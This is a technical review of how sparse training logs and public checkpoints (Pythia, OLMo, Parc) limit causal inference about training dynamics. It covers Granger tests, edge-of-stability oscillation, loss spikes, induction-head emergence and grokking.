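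The published simulations mostly used easier systems, with functions randomly chosen to be linear or nonlinear and noise randomly chosen to be normal or non-normal. Liu and colleagues generated graphs of five quantities, kept one step in every two to five, collected 600 to 1,200 records, and repeated each setting 100 times. Their method had the highest F1 score in every setting, though its accuracy fell slightly at longer spacings. The comparison included the 2015 method based on non-normal noise and an independence-based method that allows for hidden variables. Surprisingly, both scored slightly lower than two methods that ignore skipped steps. Modelling the skipped steps does not guarantee a better graph if the model's other assumptions are wrong.

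They also applied the method to brain scans of 558 people in an Alzheimer's study, each with two visits six months apart. It placed the start of brain shrinkage in the hippocampus and nearby regions, matching clinical findings, whereas a method that ignores skipped steps placed it in the frontal lobe. The match with clinical findings is encouraging, but nobody knows the true graph.

### How ordinary tests perform on thinned data

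Most researchers will run a standard test on whatever record they have. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) measured how much the test's outcome depends on the settings. They simulated a smoothly varying X and a Y that follows it with a delay of about 50 steps, with four parts signal to one part noise. They varied how many past values the test could use and how many steps they discarded between values.

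When every step was kept, Granger tests were unreliable unless they used at least 50 past values, and transfer entropy worked only when the number of past values matched the delay. Butler and colleagues also fixed the number of past values at five and thinned the data. The Granger test then did best when the delay spanned one to five recorded intervals, which for a 50-step delay meant keeping every 10th to every 50th step. Several newer machine learning methods were just as sensitive to the number of past values and the spacing of the recorded steps, and the best settings differed between methods.

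The spacing of a log's entries and the number of past values a test uses give a rough idea of which influences the test could detect. Five past values from a log with an entry every 10 steps cover delays of 10 to 50 steps, and five past checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps cover delays of 1,000 to 5,000. Choosing these settings well requires knowing the delay, which is often what the researcher wants to learn. Butler and colleagues consider only stationary processes with one delay. They suggest looking for a minimum recording rate for causal inference, similar to the one for reconstructing a signal, but leave open whether one exists.

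Winkler and colleagues compared three tests on simulated data in which X drives Y and Y has no effect on X. The standard Granger test checks each direction separately. The net test takes the difference in strength between the two directions and reports only the stronger one. The time-reversed test checks whether that difference shrinks when the series runs backwards. The simulated systems had five steps of memory and random coefficients. Each series had 2,000 values after skipping or averaging, and they repeated each setting 300 times. The net and time-reversed tests produced no false findings with either skipped or averaged data and were more robust than the standard test.

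This result supports comparing the two directions instead of testing each one for significance, at least if the influence is one-way. If X and Y drive each other, the net test still gives only one direction. The simulations averaged both series in the same way, so they don't cover logs that mix averages with snapshots, where time reversal confirmed the wrong direction in the earlier calculation. They also kept 2,000 values at every spacing, which would take a run of two million steps at a spacing of 1,000 steps.

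### How well the assumptions fit training

All the recovery methods described here require the influences to stay the same over the record, and most also require stable averages and variances. But during training the loss falls, the weights grow, and the sensitivity of one layer to another changes. An influence that operates only while a circuit forms may act just once, between two checkpoints, and data from the rest of the run will not help to recover it.

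The learning-rate schedule sets the step size throughout the run, so it is a common cause of nearly everything in the record. Suppose neither X nor Y affects the other, but both adjust to the current step size, X by 10% of the remaining gap per step and Y by 1%. After a sudden cut in the step size, X completes half its change in 7 steps and Y in 69. X will appear to lead Y and will help predict it in any record that leaves out the schedule. Including the schedule as another variable helps, since it is known exactly. But within one run, the schedule and all the other trends are fixed functions of the step number, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

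Repeated runs would help with both problems. If many runs share a configuration and differ only in their random seeds, a researcher can subtract the average over runs at each step, which removes the common trend and the direct effect of the schedule. Pairs of checkpoints from the same two steps in every run then correspond to the 558 people with two visits each, and the influences would have to stay constant only between those two steps. This works poorly around a sudden transition, because runs reach it at different steps, which makes the differences between them large and far from linear. Training many runs is also practical only for small models. Researchers mostly have one run per configuration, with perhaps 150 checkpoints, while most of the simulations above used hundreds or thousands of records of a process that never changed.

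Matrix roots, rate matrices and ITSY all depend on a linear model, and a linear approximation that holds over one step may fail over 1,000 steps. The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues allow nonlinear influences, but both still assume there are no hidden common causes. A handful of summaries can't include every common cause in a network with millions of weights. For example, the optimizer's running means carry information from many earlier steps, and logs usually omit them.

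The assumption of independent noise may be the least suitable one for neural network training. Most of the randomness in training comes from the choice of each batch, and the same batch affects the loss, the gradient norm and the weights in the same step, so the shocks to these quantities are not independent. In the example at the start of this section, the independence assumption ruled out the wrong sign. If the shocks to X and Y could have a correlation of 0.34, a system in which X lowers Y by 0.23 would fit the record exactly as well as the true one, in which X raises Y by 1.

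Correlated shocks also cause solver errors. If two quantities each depend on their own past and respond to the same batches, but don't influence each other, they will be joined by a two-headed arrow and no ordinary arrow. At a spacing of two steps, no step-level graph of the two quantities produces that combination. A solver that has to return the best compromise will either drop the two-headed arrow or add an influence that doesn't exist.

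At the other extreme, full-batch training has no random shocks after the start, so a method that relies on the shape or covariance of the noise cannot be used.

The noise in training is unusually well documented. The random seed and the data order determine which batch the program used at every step, including steps that weren't recorded. A researcher can therefore include properties of those batches, such as their length or difficulty, as known inputs and remove much of the noise that the measured quantities share. The order is normally random, so a batch's properties don't depend on the state of the model when the batch arrives. This makes the effect of the data on each quantity much easier to estimate than the effect of one quantity, X, on another, Y. To estimate the effect of X on Y from the effects of the data, the researcher would still have to know that a batch affects Y only through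 X, which is rarely plausible when every batch changes all the weights.

If researchers have kept everything that determines the next step, they can often replay a training run from a checkpoint and compute the skipped values instead of inferring them, which isn't possible with brain scans or river gauges. Replaying from one checkpoint with many data orders would also provide repeated samples from the same starting state, which is closer to what the recovery methods assume than one long run is. Researchers could also test the recovery methods on a replayed stretch by logging every step, thinning the log to the usual spacing, applying a method, and comparing its answer with the complete record and with interventions on copies of the run.

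## Training runs logged at close intervals: how fast one quantity follows another

The risk of misreading a sparse log depends on how quickly the quantities in a run respond to one another, which we can measure only in runs logged at close intervals. These response times vary widely. Some quantities reverse direction at every step, while an induction head may form a thousand steps after the previous-token head it relies on.

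### Quantities that reverse at every step

In the earlier linear examples, a quantity that overshoots and swings back caused some of the most confusing effects of skipping steps. Gradient descent produces such quantities whenever the step size is large for the curvature of the loss. Take the loss $\tfrac12 q x^2$, where $x$ is the error in a single weight and $q$ is the curvature. The gradient is $qx$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

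$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta q)\,x_t.$$

With $\eta q = 1.9$, each step multiplies the error by −0.9. Starting from 1, the error goes to −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 and 0.656. A record of every second step contains only 1, 0.81 and 0.656, which looks like smooth decay. With $\eta q = 0.1$, each step multiplies the error by 0.9, and the record of every second step is identical.

Raising the step size by 5% has opposite effects in the two cases. In the second case the error shrinks faster, because each step now multiplies it by 0.895. In the first case the factor becomes −0.995, so the error almost stops shrinking. Logging the loss at every step wouldn't distinguish the cases, because the loss depends on $x^2$ and falls by the same 19% per step in both. Logging the sign of the gradient would, because it alternates only in the first case. Averaging also hides the alternation, since the mean of the first two errors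 in the first case is only 0.05.

As in the earlier examples, the apparent influence on an alternating quantity depends on whether the spacing is an odd or even number of steps. The difference between odd and even spacings fades as the spacing grows, and is gone by about 100 steps for a quantity that is multiplied by −0.9 at each step.

Real networks often train in this regime. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent moves towards it on its own. As *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises the finding, the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) first rises and then hovers around $2/\eta$. At that value the multiplier $1-\eta q$ is −1. Researchers call this the edge of stability. A 2022 follow-up found similar thresholds for optimizers with momentum and for adaptive ones such as Adam.

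Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, give Adam's stability threshold as $2(1+\beta_1)/(\eta(1-\beta_1))$, or $38/\eta$ at the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, for curvature measured after Adam has rescaled each weight. They prove that on a simple quadratic loss, Adam has an exact two-step cycle in which the error alternates between two points and the gradient reverses at every step. Snapshots taken an even number of steps apart would show the same error each time.

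In real networks trained on the full batch, consecutive gradients also repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions. This happened in fully connected networks, image models, recurrent networks and GPT-2 medium, and with several variants of Adam. Averaging the weights over time suppressed the oscillation and made the loss curves smoother and often lower, so a researcher who measured only the averaged weights would miss the oscillation.

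Fong and Yang trace the behaviour to a feedback loop between the gradient and $v$, Adam's running mean of the squared gradient. When the steps are too large for the curvature, the weights overshoot, the gradients grow, and $v$ rises, which shortens later steps. Once the steps are too small to overshoot, the gradients shrink, $v$ decays, and the steps lengthen again.

The two halves of this loop run at very different speeds. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ can fall by at most 0.1% per step, so the effective step size needs about 190 steps to grow by 10%. Without momentum, once the effective step size is 10% above the threshold, the gradient grows by 20% per step until $v$ catches up, a rate of tenfold in about 13 steps. A log with an entry every 100 steps would show the slow build-up but usually miss the burst that ends it.

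### Reversal with small batches

The reversal is much weaker in language models, which train on small random batches. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 130 million parameters with Muon, an optimizer that gives all directions in a weight matrix's update roughly equal strength. They measured the cosine between consecutive updates, which is −1 for an exact reversal and 0 for updates at right angles. Without momentum, the median cosine was between −0.048 and −0.032 at the four step sizes they tried. With momentum of 0.95, it was +0.712, because momentum carries much of each update into the next. Models of a billion parameters also had negative cosines, though far from −1, and the largest batches gave the most negative values.

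A cosine near zero doesn't rule out strong alternation in part of a network. If 4% of the update's squared length reversed exactly at each step and the rest pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine would be −0.04. Chen and colleagues found that some attention-head matrices in the middle layers had clearly more negative cosines than others.

They also checked whether the random choice of batches could cause the negative sign. In a tiny transformer, different batches at the same fixed weights gave slightly positive cosines, while consecutive steps gave negative ones on average. The reversal therefore seems to come from the movement of the weights.

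With Muon, researchers cannot infer this reversal from the curvature and have to measure it directly. Chen and colleagues construct two states with the same step size and the same curvature along the update. In one, the next update reverses exactly, while in the other it has a cosine of +1/3 with the previous update. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on small images that Muon stays stable above the threshold that bounds Adam. The paper leaves open where Muon's own boundary lies.

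One intervention by Chen and colleagues shows that the sign of an effect can depend on the time scale. They continued a 130-million-parameter run from step 7,000 with the step size halved, unchanged or doubled. Just after the doubling, an average step raised the loss. This effect had almost disappeared after 1,000 steps, and by the end of the schedule the run with the doubled step size had the lowest validation loss. Someone with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps could easily miss the early increase in loss and see only the later improvement.

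### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, often followed by a recovery. Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, studied spikes in models that learn to match images with captions. Their runs lasted 20,000 steps. For each layer they tracked

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\left(g_t^2 / v_t\right)},$$

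which stays near 1 as long as $v$ reflects the current size of the gradients. It rises far above 1 when the gradients suddenly grow and $v$ lags behind.

In the layer that turns image patches into vectors, 28 of 30 loss spikes came 1 to 8 steps after a spike in this ratio. Wortsman and colleagues estimated that a loss spike had a 1% probability of doing so by chance, so fewer than one of the 30 would be expected to. They found no such relation in the other transformer layers. A log with an entry every 50 steps would put the ratio spike and the loss spike that followed it between the same two entries at least 84% of the time.

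Adam's update equations make this order plausible. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a gradient has to be about 32 times its usual size to double $v$ in one step, compared with about ten times for $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Adam can therefore divide a very large gradient by a number that still mostly reflects earlier, smaller ones. Momentum then spreads the oversized gradient over the next ten or so updates, which may explain why the loss sometimes reacts several steps later.

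Lowering $\beta_2$ prevented the spikes, although lowering it too far slowed learning. Dividing the step size by the ratio whenever the ratio exceeded 1 also prevented them. Both changes act on the proposed cause, so they are better evidence for it than the order of events alone.

In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later described a slower process behind some spikes. As training progresses, $v$ shrinks along with the gradients, which raises the effective step size $\eta/\sqrt{v}$. In a simple quadratic problem, a spike always occurred once the effective step size crossed a threshold. Runs with smaller $\eta$ reached proportionally smaller values of $\sqrt{v}$ before spiking, as expected if the threshold is fixed.

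A spike can therefore have both a slow cause, which builds up as $v$ decays, and a warning sign a few steps before it. A sparse log might record the slow cause but miss the warning sign. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) attributes another kind of spike, the slingshot loss spike, to low numerical precision. If rounding starts a spike, neither the gradient nor $v$ is its original cause, even if one of them reliably changes first.

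The effects of a spike can also last much longer than the spike itself. Programs that train with 16-bit numbers often multiply the loss by a scale factor so that small gradients don't round to zero, and lower the factor when gradients overflow. In one run described by Wortsman and colleagues, a spike made the program lower the factor many times, and they estimate that restoring it would take thousands of steps with the default settings. A checkpoint taken 1,000 steps later would contain the lowered factor but no record of the spike that caused it.

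### From previous-token heads to induction heads

For the running example of previous-token and induction heads, the most detailed measurements of the lead come from Howe (2026), *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint. Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and longer passages sometimes repeat. Thirty of the models had two layers and the same configuration, and differed only in their random seeds. The other 15 could not develop induction heads, because ten trained on text without repeated passages and five had only one layer.

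The precursor in these runs is the previous-token score of the best head in the first layer, and an alarm goes off when it reaches 0.10. Howe counts induction as having emerged when a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reaches 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. Two nats correspond to about seven times the probability for the right token.

All 30 models developed induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came first in every one. Its median lead was 975 steps (range 825 to 1,125), and the rank correlation between alarm time and emergence time was 0.977. A rule based on the training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and it fired 25 steps too late in at least one run. The loss rule ranked the runs well because it detected the transition as it happened.

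Howe doesn't state how often the models were evaluated, but every time reported for an individual run is a multiple of 25 steps, so the interval was probably 25 steps. Each threshold crossing could then have happened at any point since the previous evaluation, which statisticians call interval censoring. In a single run, this makes a lead uncertain by up to 25 steps in either direction. That is half of the loss rule's typical lead, but it hardly matters for a lead of 975 steps.

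Previous-token heads did not form in any of the ten models trained on text without repetition, where the score stayed between 0.036 and 0.061. This is apparently because attending to the previous token doesn't help a model of this simple language unless passages repeat. Repetition in the data thus seems to cause both kinds of head to form. Before the runs, Howe had predicted that previous-token heads would form even without repetition and cause false alarms.

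The one-layer models also produced no alarms. If those models trained on text with repetition, as the design implies, this suggests that the previous-token head grows partly because a second layer uses it. The two heads would then influence each other, even though one clearly forms first.

### False alarms in a harder language

Howe then designed a "trap" language to make the precursor fail. The previous token in this language helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so a previous-token head is useful on its own. The head now formed in all ten models that could not develop induction, with alarms between steps 650 and 4,400. A previous-token head is therefore not enough to produce induction.

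A new rule combining two signals produced no false alarms in the blocked models, although either signal alone could fail. The rule gave an alarm only when the previous-token score and a small early improvement in copying were both present at the same evaluation.

| Runs that developed induction | Signal | Rank correlation with emergence | Median lead in steps | False alarms in blocked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
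| 30, simple language | Previous-token score | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| 30, simple language | Training loss | 0.977 | 50 | – |
| 10, wider model, less repetition | Previous-token score | 0.988 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| 10, different simple language | Previous-token score | 0.952 | 987.5 | 0 of 3 |
| 10, trap language | Both signals together | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| 10, trap language | Early rise in induction score | 0.988 | 550 | 0 of 10 |

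The last two rows come from the same ten runs, and both signals rank those runs almost perfectly, yet the leads differ by more than a factor of three. A lead in steps therefore depends on the measurements and thresholds chosen, and no single number gives the lead of one mechanism over another.

### A lead that stretches with the run

Howe forecast in advance that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, both in the wider model and in the different simple language. It did so in 10 of 10 runs with the wider model and 9 of 10 with the different language. But the number of steps between the alarm and induction varied with the training settings. Halving the step size multiplied it by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35.

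The alarm's timing was much more stable as a fraction of the time to emergence. Across 80 runs, the median fraction was 0.843, and half of the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865. Howe noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needed a separate test. Five new runs used a step size not used before, and in all five, emergence came at 1.11 to 1.36 times the time of the alarm, as forecast.

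The ratio could be stable even if the first head does not trigger the second. A lower step size slows down almost everything in a network, so the ratio would stay roughly constant if some shared process set the pace for both heads. The high rank correlation could also have a shared cause, since a seed that makes a model learn quickly would bring both events forward.

Showing an influence would require holding back or supplying one of the heads, as Singh and colleagues did when they supplied the first layer's computations. Howe's blocked models come closer to such a test than comparing times does, but removing the repetition or the second layer changes far more than one head.

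The results also cover only one ability, in networks of at most two layers trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before the runs but did not use an outside registry. The study needed dozens of runs with the same configuration, which public checkpoint suites do not provide.

### A good predictor that fails under intervention

Howe's other experiments use 466 runs of small networks that grok, which means they fit their training examples early but generalize to new examples only much later and rather suddenly. In ordinary runs, the weight norm was a useful predictor of when a network would generalize. In other runs, interventions held the norm at levels where ordinary runs never generalize, and the norm's median lead fell to zero.

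A forecaster that combined several signals failed in the same way, although its median warning in ordinary runs was 10,400 steps. But a direct probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning in the changed runs.

A Granger test on the ordinary runs would probably find that the weight norm helps predict grokking. The interventions show that the norm doesn't have to reach its usual range before grokking, although it could still affect when grokking happens. Recording the ordinary runs more often wouldn't reveal this, because the norm and performance change together in all of them.

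Another measure, based on the spectrum of the network's internal quantities, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning but then failed a test on new runs. Howe found that it had mostly detected whether someone had intervened in a run, not whether the network was about to improve.

### Transfer entropy during grokking

Pomarico and colleagues calculated transfer entropies between the components of their image classifiers, using one pass through the training data as the time step. For their 36-pixel clothing images, each pass contains roughly 70 updates, so even this record omits most of the steps at which one component could affect another.

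The researchers conclude that the component that recognises sneakers drives the one that recognises dresses. When the estimate included the last two or three sweeps, the transfer entropy in this direction was about 1.5 standard deviations higher than in a second task, which used satellite images of farmland. With only the most informative pixels, the difference rose to 2.8 standard deviations.

This is weak evidence of direction, because it compares two tasks and doesn't test the influence against zero or against the reverse influence. Transfer entropy in the reverse direction, from dresses to sneakers, was also higher in the clothing task than in the farmland task, by about 0.8 standard deviations.

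The components also share every tensor in the chain except at the point where the program is making changes, so almost every update affects all three within the same sweep. The sneaker component took shape a few sweeps before the dress component. If it simply responds faster to the same updates, its past values can help predict the dress component even if it has no effect on that component.

The main transition in the clothing task happened around the tenth sweep, which leaves few observations from the period that matters most. Pomarico and colleagues varied the number of past sweeps in the estimate from one to ten, but their main results all use every sweep. They don't show whether the apparent direction would also appear in a coarser record or in a record of single updates.

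### Changes in the spectrum before grokking

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), another single-author study, relates grokking to the directions in which the weights move. The method takes a window of about 10 to 30 successive updates and measures the gap in strength between the few dominant directions of movement and the rest. Its formal time unit is one training step. Xu treats the gap as the cause, arguing that abrupt changes in learning happen when it opens or collapses.

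Changes in the gap preceded grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it. However, weight decay acts on every weight at every step, so it could cause both the change in the gap and the grokking.

The window also makes it less clear which quantity changed first. Xu defines it in one place as starting at the stated step and in another as ending there. A ten-update window that starts at the stated step includes nine later updates, so the value logged for that step can reflect a change that hasn't happened yet, as it can with a centred moving average. With that labelling, a lead shorter than the window would be weak evidence that one quantity changed before the other.

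### What happens when someone thins a dense record

No published study appears to have thinned or averaged a dense training log and then repeated a causal analysis on it. The closest test, by Honarvar (2026) in *Mode Dynamics*, concerns the directions in which weights move, not how quantities influence each other. Honarvar splits the weight changes between recorded checkpoints into modes, which are directions along which many weights move in fixed proportion, and calculates how much each mode changes the network's output.

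The test used five small transformers that learned an induction task over 100,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent. Honarvar saved the weights every 100 steps and repeated the analysis with only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint. The overlaps in the table compare the five leading modes from each reduced set of checkpoints with those from the full set. An overlap of 1 means the two sets of modes span the same directions, and two random sets in a network of this size would have an overlap below 0.001.

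| Spacing in steps | Modes needed for 90% of the summed effect | Overlap of the leading modes | Overlap of their effects on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.743 | 0.595 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.527 | 0.431 |

A few modes account for most of the change in the output at every spacing, but which modes they are depends heavily on the spacing. The coarser record also makes training look slightly simpler than the finer one. Even a record with a spacing of 100 steps is incomplete, and Honarvar did not analyse every step.

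The effect of an intervention depends on which mode it removes. In a related experiment, Honarvar found the leading modes of a 10,000-step run from checkpoints 10 steps apart, then restarted training from the same initial weights and removed the part of every gradient that lay along those modes. With only the first mode removed, accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 was 29.8%, compared with 95.7% in the normal runs. When a different mode with a similar amount of movement was removed instead, accuracy was 89.1%. Removing three or five leading modes did not consistently do more damage than removing one.

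This is good evidence that the leading modes matter for learning the task, but the experiment used only modes from the 10-step record. Modes chosen from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would probably be partly different directions, and removing them might lead to a different conclusion about what training depends on.

Researchers may not need new training runs for the missing test. Howe describes a public release of 118 language-model runs with closely spaced circuit measurements. Researchers could keep only every 40th evaluation, which would widen the spacing from 25 steps to 1,000, and then run a Granger test or a simple comparison of threshold crossings on both the full and thinned records. The blocked models would help show how often the thinned record suggests an influence that cannot exist.

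## Public checkpoint suites: which orderings they support

Few researchers can train dozens of closely logged models, so most studies of how language models develop rely on checkpoints that someone else saved. These checkpoints often show that one thing was present before another, but rarely how long before. Some published orderings result solely from the choice of checkpoints.

### Release schedules

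Many of the studies described so far use Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia*, the 2023 paper by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues that introduced the suite, describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, each with 154 public checkpoints. The models come in eight sizes, and each size was trained once on a large text collection and once on the same collection with duplicates removed. According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, checkpoints were saved at step 0, at steps that double from 1 to 512, and at every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, according to Pythia Paths, a website with notes on the suite, so a full run uses just under 300 billion.

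The amount of training almost doubles between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, and doubles again by step 2,000. By the end of the run, each gap between checkpoints adds less than 1%. Researchers can therefore use these checkpoints to date late changes precisely relative to the length of the run, but early ones only to within a factor of about two. Published measurements can be sparser than the checkpoints themselves. Pythia Paths counts official test results for only 27 of the 154 checkpoints of one 70-million-parameter model.

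Parc, a newer suite, covers early training more closely than Pythia. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) released it in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. It has 18 small models, with six random seeds for each of three architectures. Each run lasts 4,000 steps and has 73 checkpoints. Each step uses fewer tokens than a Pythia step, so a full Parc run uses 2.1 billion tokens, the same number as Pythia's first 1,000 steps, for which Pythia has only 12 checkpoints.

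Larger models tend to have wider gaps between checkpoints. In published analyses of OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, neighbouring checkpoints are often 20 billion tokens apart, the amount of data Pythia uses in about 9,500 steps. Some comparisons with both OLMo 2 and the newer OLMo 3 use this spacing. Apertus, another open release from 2025, also provides intermediate checkpoints for its models with 8 and 70 billion weights.

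For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models and studied only the final weights, including those of separate pretraining runs on 10 to 320 billion tokens. The step size is usually reduced towards the end of a run, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can look worse than a completed shorter run. Comparing only final weights avoids this problem. But weights from separate runs don't form a time series, so they can't show the order of events within any one run.

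### What the gaps hide

A public checkpoint suite can date an event only to the gap between two checkpoints, a limitation called interval censoring. If previous-token heads and induction heads both form within the same gap, the suite can't show which formed first.

Besides training new models, Howe examined five public Pythia runs of models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. At step 512, the best previous-token score was 0.37, about ten times its starting level. The best induction score was only 0.019, and the models had almost no advantage in predicting repeated text (0.022 nats). At step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93 and the advantage was 9.7 nats.

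All five runs made this jump at the same checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens. Howe considers this consistent with the theory that training settings determine when induction appears, since the five runs share the same batch size and text length. But there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so the runs would appear to coincide even if they jumped at different steps in that interval. In Howe's own 30 runs with identical settings, the slowest model took 1.31 times as long as the fastest to develop induction. A difference of that size among the Pythia runs could go undetected. The public checkpoints do rule out any of the five models taking more than about twice as long as another.

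Howe then applied the same thresholds to two generations of OLMo. The table shows when each event must have happened and which leads are compatible with the checkpoints.

| Run | Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | Copying advantage reaches 2 nats | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five runs | By 1.07 billion tokens | Between 1.07 and 2.10 billion | More than 0, less than 2.10 billion |
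| OLMo 1 | By 8 billion | Between 8 and 12 billion | More than 0, less than 12 billion |
| OLMo 2 | By 1 billion | Between 1 and 21 billion | More than 0, less than 21 billion |

In OLMo 2, the previous-token score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, while the copying advantage was slightly negative, at −0.14 nats. This supports previous-token attention developing before induction, but the lead could be very short. In Howe's small models, induction usually followed the alarm after 11% to 36% more training. If OLMo 2 behaved the same way, induction would have appeared before 1.36 billion tokens. The public record is consistent with that timing, but also with induction appearing at 20 billion tokens.

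Other thresholds would hide the order. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.10, Pythia's previous-token heads would appear to form in the same gap between checkpoints as induction. OLMo 1 had a copying advantage of 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, so with a threshold of 0.5 nats, both the head and the ability would count as present at that checkpoint.

Howe sometimes gives leads as a number of checkpoints, which can be misleading on an uneven schedule. A lead of eight Pythia checkpoints spans 996 steps if it ends at step 1,000, but later in the run it spans 8,000 steps. Counting only the checkpoints a study chose to examine makes the problem worse.

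Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, searched for internal features that help a model match verbs to their subjects. They used the model's accuracy and internal activity across many checkpoints to choose four from Pythia 1B, at steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. They found some features that mattered mainly at step 2,000. Such a feature could have become important at any time between steps 512 and 2,000, and stopped being important at any time between steps 2,000 and 143,000. The method shows which features matter at the chosen checkpoints, but gives only a very rough idea of the order in which features changed.

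### Properties already present at the first checkpoint

If a property is already fully developed at the first checkpoint a study includes, the study can't show when it developed. This affects the main result of *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), that models hold information in a readable form before it can be used to steer them.

Xun studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints: steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. On four kinds of task, Xun measured:

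- whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, could read the answer;
- whether the model's own output favoured the right answer;
- whether pushing the internal values in the direction the probe reads changed the output more than random pushes of the same size.

The probes scored at least 0.990 in every model at step 1,000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The outputs developed much more slowly. In the largest model, their score rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of the pushes was within the range produced by random pushes.

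These results show that at step 1,000 a probe could find information that the outputs barely reflected. They don't show how long the information had been there, or whether training had put it there. A probe can sometimes find an answer in an untrained network because the wording of the prompt already reveals it. The public Pythia checkpoints from step 0 to step 512 could be used to test this, but Xun's selection starts at step 1,000.

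The claim about order is weaker. Probe scores were already near their maximum at the first checkpoint, so the study could not have observed any other property developing before them. Xun reports that readability came first in 11 of 11 cases, with no reversals. But Xun defines these 11 as the cases whose milestones came in the expected order, so the agreement is at least partly due to how the study selected them. The full study had 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task.

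Steering almost never worked, which also makes it hard to say that it comes later. The only significant improvement occurred in the 12-billion-weight model at step 8,000, with an effect 2.49 standard deviations above that of random pushes. The effect was not significant at step 4,000 or 16,000, so it could have lasted for a few steps or for almost 12,000. Xun says the checkpoints are too far apart to resolve such an effect and draws no conclusion about its timing.

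The effect at step 8,000 could also be chance. If the 48 results were independent and normally distributed, about one would exceed +2 even if pushing never worked. The effect was also small. No average effect in the study exceeded 0.016, while the typical effect of a random push in the largest model was 0.0328. Researchers could check whether the effect persists at the ten unused public checkpoints around step 8,000, between steps 4,000 and 16,000, which would require no new training.

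Four pushes made the output significantly worse, all in the first 2,000 steps. This is harder to attribute to chance, but it may result from the design of the test. Xun used a push of fixed length, while the model's natural activity in the probe's direction grew during training. In the largest model, the push was about 26 times as large as typical activity at step 1,000 but less than half as large at the end. The early test therefore pushed the model much further from its normal state than the late one did. Xun reports that in the combinations where the standard push had no effect, other strengths had none either, so a stronger late push might not help. Even so, the model may use a different direction from the probe's, so a failed push doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information.

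The published scores only partly support Xun's further conclusion that outputs catch up later in larger models. The model with 6.9 billion weights first passes a score of 0.75 between steps 8,000 and 16,000, while the models with 2.8 billion and 12 billion first pass it between steps 16,000 and 32,000.

### Behaviours that come and go

Dating an event by the first checkpoint that shows it assumes the event happens once and lasts. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports several behaviours in OLMo 3 and Apertus that violate this assumption.

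In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem breaks the pattern, so a model has to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the count. The OLMo 3 model with 32 billion weights was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. A researcher with only the middle checkpoint would conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

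Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in other tests. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the same model could name a historical figure from biographical clues about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about that person swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Common benchmarks stayed stable, so the swings don't mean that the whole model was getting better and worse. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they can't be explained by small changes tipping a score over a threshold.

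These checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, so they don't show whether the behaviour switches once or many times between them. Wen and colleagues trained saved checkpoints for one more step and found almost no change, even with a large step size. Reversals at every step, like those at the edge of stability, are therefore an unlikely explanation, but oscillations over hundreds or thousands of steps remain possible. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

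Wen and colleagues suspect that the data in each stretch of training determines whether the model follows shallow patterns or works out the answer. In a small experiment, they continued training on data chosen to favour one or the other, and the behaviour settled in the intended direction. If they are right, data order can be a common cause of changes in several behaviours. In Pythia, models of all sizes see the same data in the same order. A change that occurs at the same step in several sizes may therefore come from the data at that step, so the sizes don't count as independent repetitions.

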